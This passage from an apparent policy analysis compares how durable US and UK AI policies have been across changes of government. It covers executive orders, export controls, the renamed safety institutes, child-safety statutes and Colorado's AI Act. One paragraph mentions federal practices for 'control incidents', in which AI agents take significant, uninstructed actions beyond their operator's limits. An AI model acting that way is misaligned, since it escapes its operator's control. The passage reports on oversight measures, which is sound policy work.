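| Cyber sanctions, 2015 | National security | Executive order | Kept |
| Limits on chip sales to China, 2022 and 2023 | National security | Agency rules | Narrowed in December 2025 |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese AI, 2023 | National security | Executive order, later a statute | Kept and widened |
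| Reporting duty for frontier developers, 2023 | National security, within a mixed order | Executive order | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | National security | Agency rule | Ended in May 2025 |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Research and American leadership | Statute | Kept |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Mixed, later national security | Office within an agency | Renamed twice and narrowed |
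| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Mixed, later national security | Government unit | Renamed and narrowed, but well funded |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Child safety | Statute | Kept, with tighter rules |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Child safety | Statute | Kept |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Child safety and privacy | Statute | In force, but no change of president yet |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Consumer protection and civil rights | State statute | Replaced in May 2026 under the same governor |

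### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required the commerce secretary to make companies tell the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a powerful "dual-use foundation model", as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations for most models. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The reporting requirement did not allow officials to stop a release.

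The duty's legal basis was weak. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Congress had meant that law for concrete supply and production crises and that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 Biden-era actions on subjects from climate to immigration. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counts 67 executive orders among them and calls it the most extensive set of revocations ever issued in one order. The AI order was still a specific target, because the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it and had accused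 it of imposing left-wing ideas on AI.

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by warning of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition as well as risks to national security. That breadth won it support from several constituencies, but it also meant that a president who disliked the parts on discrimination could revoke the reporting duty along with them. A separate order on weapons and cyberattacks might have lasted longer.

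Trump partly revived the idea in June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. CIO Dive called the order "a striking about-face", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

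The new order places much weaker demands on developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval. The government's interest in seeing frontier models early therefore survived a change of president, with a gap of about 16 months, but the developer's duty to report did not.

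### The American and British institutes

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the statement gave the centre mostly national security work. It would evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation.

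People immediately disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

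MacKenzie's reading held up well for about a year. CAISI kept the testing agreements the institute had signed in August 2024, though it renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, and added three more companies in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An outside evaluator would struggle to get such access without a company's trust.

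The centre then declined without anyone abolishing it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that it had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that the administration was presenting model safety as a security matter that needed executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, the security framing helped keep the testing going but also made it easier to keep the results from the public.

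By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to "non-statutory documents"; a president cannot change the wording of an act of Congress.

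The renamed centre still does some safety work. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for AI developers. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits. Lutnick's 2025 statement had not mentioned loss of control. The same administration took up the subject in 2026, presumably because of that summer's break-ins. One of the voluntary practices is to notify the government, and the FRONTIER Act would make a similar duty enforceable with a penalty.

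Britain's AI institute also survived a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The British and American institutes both began without the power to make developers hand over models, and both governments moved them towards security. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one's, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million. The framing and legal basis were too similar in the two countries to explain that gap.

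### Chip exports and the AI diffusion rule

Export controls are the clearest example of security framing in AI policy, and presidents have changed them repeatedly. The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule in its last week in office. The rule let about 18 allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and other adversaries almost entirely cut off. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

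Trump's officials preferred to negotiate with individual countries. The Commerce Department later let G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Biden's officials had much the same goal when they defended the caps on chip sales to such countries.

Older limits on chip sales to China lasted longer. Biden's rules of 2022 and 2023 effectively kept Nvidia's H200 out of the country, and Trump kept that restriction for almost a year before agreeing in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.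 None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

The government's power to license exports, which Congress had made permanent in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed the same throughout. The FTC's authority over deception likewise outlasted its order against Rytr. Neither power commits later officials to using it in a particular way.

Congress also exempted export controls from most of the ordinary procedure for making and repealing rules, which requires public notice and comment. The exemption allowed officials to drop the diffusion rule quickly. Supporters of security framing value being able to impose new restrictions quickly, but a later administration can use the same exemption to lift them.

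### Laws that protect children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It has lasted through five changes of party in the White House. In January 2025 the FTC, under Lina Khan, voted unanimously to tighten the rules under the act, and in April the commission published the new rules under Andrew Ferguson. In many cases a company now needs separate permission from a parent to share a child's data with outsiders, and the commission said this includes sharing it to train AI.

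The act has survived partly because its scope is modest. It does not cover teenagers or require products to be safe. Also, only Congress could repeal it, and nobody has had much reason to try.

A second child safety law, passed the same day in the same spending package, did not last. The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime to put commercial material "harmful to minors" on the web without checking ages. Courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it. Administrations of both parties defended it, but the Supreme Court refused the government's final appeal in 2009. Both laws were statutes passed by the same Congress to protect children, and the main difference was that the first regulated data while the second restricted speech. A law like the second might do better today, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires age checks on pornography sites. But the GUARD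 Act would probably still face a court challenge, however many senators vote for it.

The Take It Down Act is limited evidence that child safety framing helps AI policies survive a change of administration. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. Both chambers passed it in 2025, the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it that May. The bill therefore survived a change of president, but it has been law only under Trump. It also deals only with images that already exist, and does not require testing of the models that produce them.

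Britain is a fairer test, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute. The Conservatives passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Labour put its main duties into force in 2025. Online services must assess the risks their products pose to children and take proportionate steps to reduce them, which is close to the process duty that Sonia Livingstone recommends. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

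The act had already lost one of its duties while the Conservatives were in office. The bill that Boris Johnson's government introduced in 2022 would have made the largest platforms address legal but harmful material that adults might see. Critics called this censorship, and Sunak's government removed the duty that November but kept the equivalent protection for children. Because both duties were in the same bill and the same party was in power throughout, this is the best evidence in these cases that the child safety frame itself can protect a duty. That protection may not last indefinitely, since Labour had wanted a stronger act from the start but Reform UK, a right-wing party, has promised to repeal it.

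### The effect of the legal instrument

The child safety policies in the table survived more often than the security policies, possibly because of their legal form rather than their framing. All the child safety policies were statutes, while most of the security policies were executive actions. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

A fair comparison is between policies of the same legal type. Security and technology statutes have also lasted. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act over Trump's veto as part of the fiscal 2021 defence act, and it is still in the U.S. Code after two changes of president. However, it organises federal research and imposes no requirements on developers.

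Executive orders are vulnerable to a new president whatever their subject. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's orders on lowering prescription drug costs and on reopening schools and early childhood providers, though the schools order was largely out of date by then.

Some security orders survived changes of administration. In 2015 Barack Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks so that the Treasury could freeze the attackers' assets. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and every president since has renewed it. When Trump told Congress that he had revoked Biden's AI order, he added that this emergency "remains in effect". Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology was not on Trump's list of revoked orders, and Congress wrote a wider version into the fiscal 2026 defence act.

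Both of those orders mainly targeted foreign rivals, while the reporting duty fell on American developers. Security policies may therefore survive changes of administration if they leave domestic AI companies alone, which would not help an advocate who wants those companies to test their models. The diffusion rule also fits this pattern, since Nvidia lobbied hard against it.

Whether a policy was a statute or an executive action probably explains more of the table than its framing does, but the framing affects which of the two is used. Presidents have broad emergency and trade powers over security and hardly any over children's products, so security framing tends to produce executive actions, which are easy to undo. Child safety campaigners usually have to persuade a legislature. They often fail, but the few bills that pass are hard to repeal. The best way for security advocates to make their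 rules last is to get them into the annual defence act, as the sponsors of the chip bills are trying to do.

Even a statute may go unenforced. In April 2024 Congress, citing national security, passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the delay several times until the company completed a deal a year later. The law was not repealed during that year, but it had little practical effect.

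### Why some programmes last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts if it changes which groups are organised and what they have invested in. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes and business plans around competition, and soon no powerful group wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left intact the groups that had lobbied for them, and Congress gradually created new loopholes.

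The children's privacy act fits his account. The FTC approves private programmes that check whether companies comply, and other firms sell ways to verify a parent's consent. Those businesses would lose customers if Congress repealed the act. Biden's reporting duty had no such defenders. It inconvenienced a few developers, benefited everyone else slightly, and ended before any business came to depend on it.

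In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to end a programme as its party composition moved away from that of the Congress that created it. Executive orders are an extreme case of this problem, because an order may have only a single president behind it. The finding suggests that a law with strong support in both parties should be safer, though the study covered programmes, and the pattern may differ for duties on private companies.

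### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act lost its main duties without any change of party or governor. Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024. It covered AI that companies used to make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Developers had to explain how they had evaluated their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems had to assess their impact every year.

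Businesses complained about the cost, and Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original duties took effect and before any ruling in the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as "notice-based", and according to Moriarty, it uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for judging bias. Colorado still forbids discrimination, but a company can now comply largely by telling people about its system, without the assessments that might have revealed a problem.

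Democrats controlled the state throughout, so a change of party can't explain the replacement. Patashnik's account explains it better. The companies that would have had to pay for the assessments were already organised, while the auditors and compliance firms that might have defended the duty had not yet earned anything from it. Most of the people it protected would not have known that their rejections were automated.

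Timing was a weakness in other cases too. The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule two days before the compliance date, Biden's officials never finalised quarterly reporting, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied. A duty seems most vulnerable after it becomes law but before compliance is required. Illinois's frontier law has this weakness because its compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. Until then, developers can lobby against the audits, and few auditors will have a business that depends on them.
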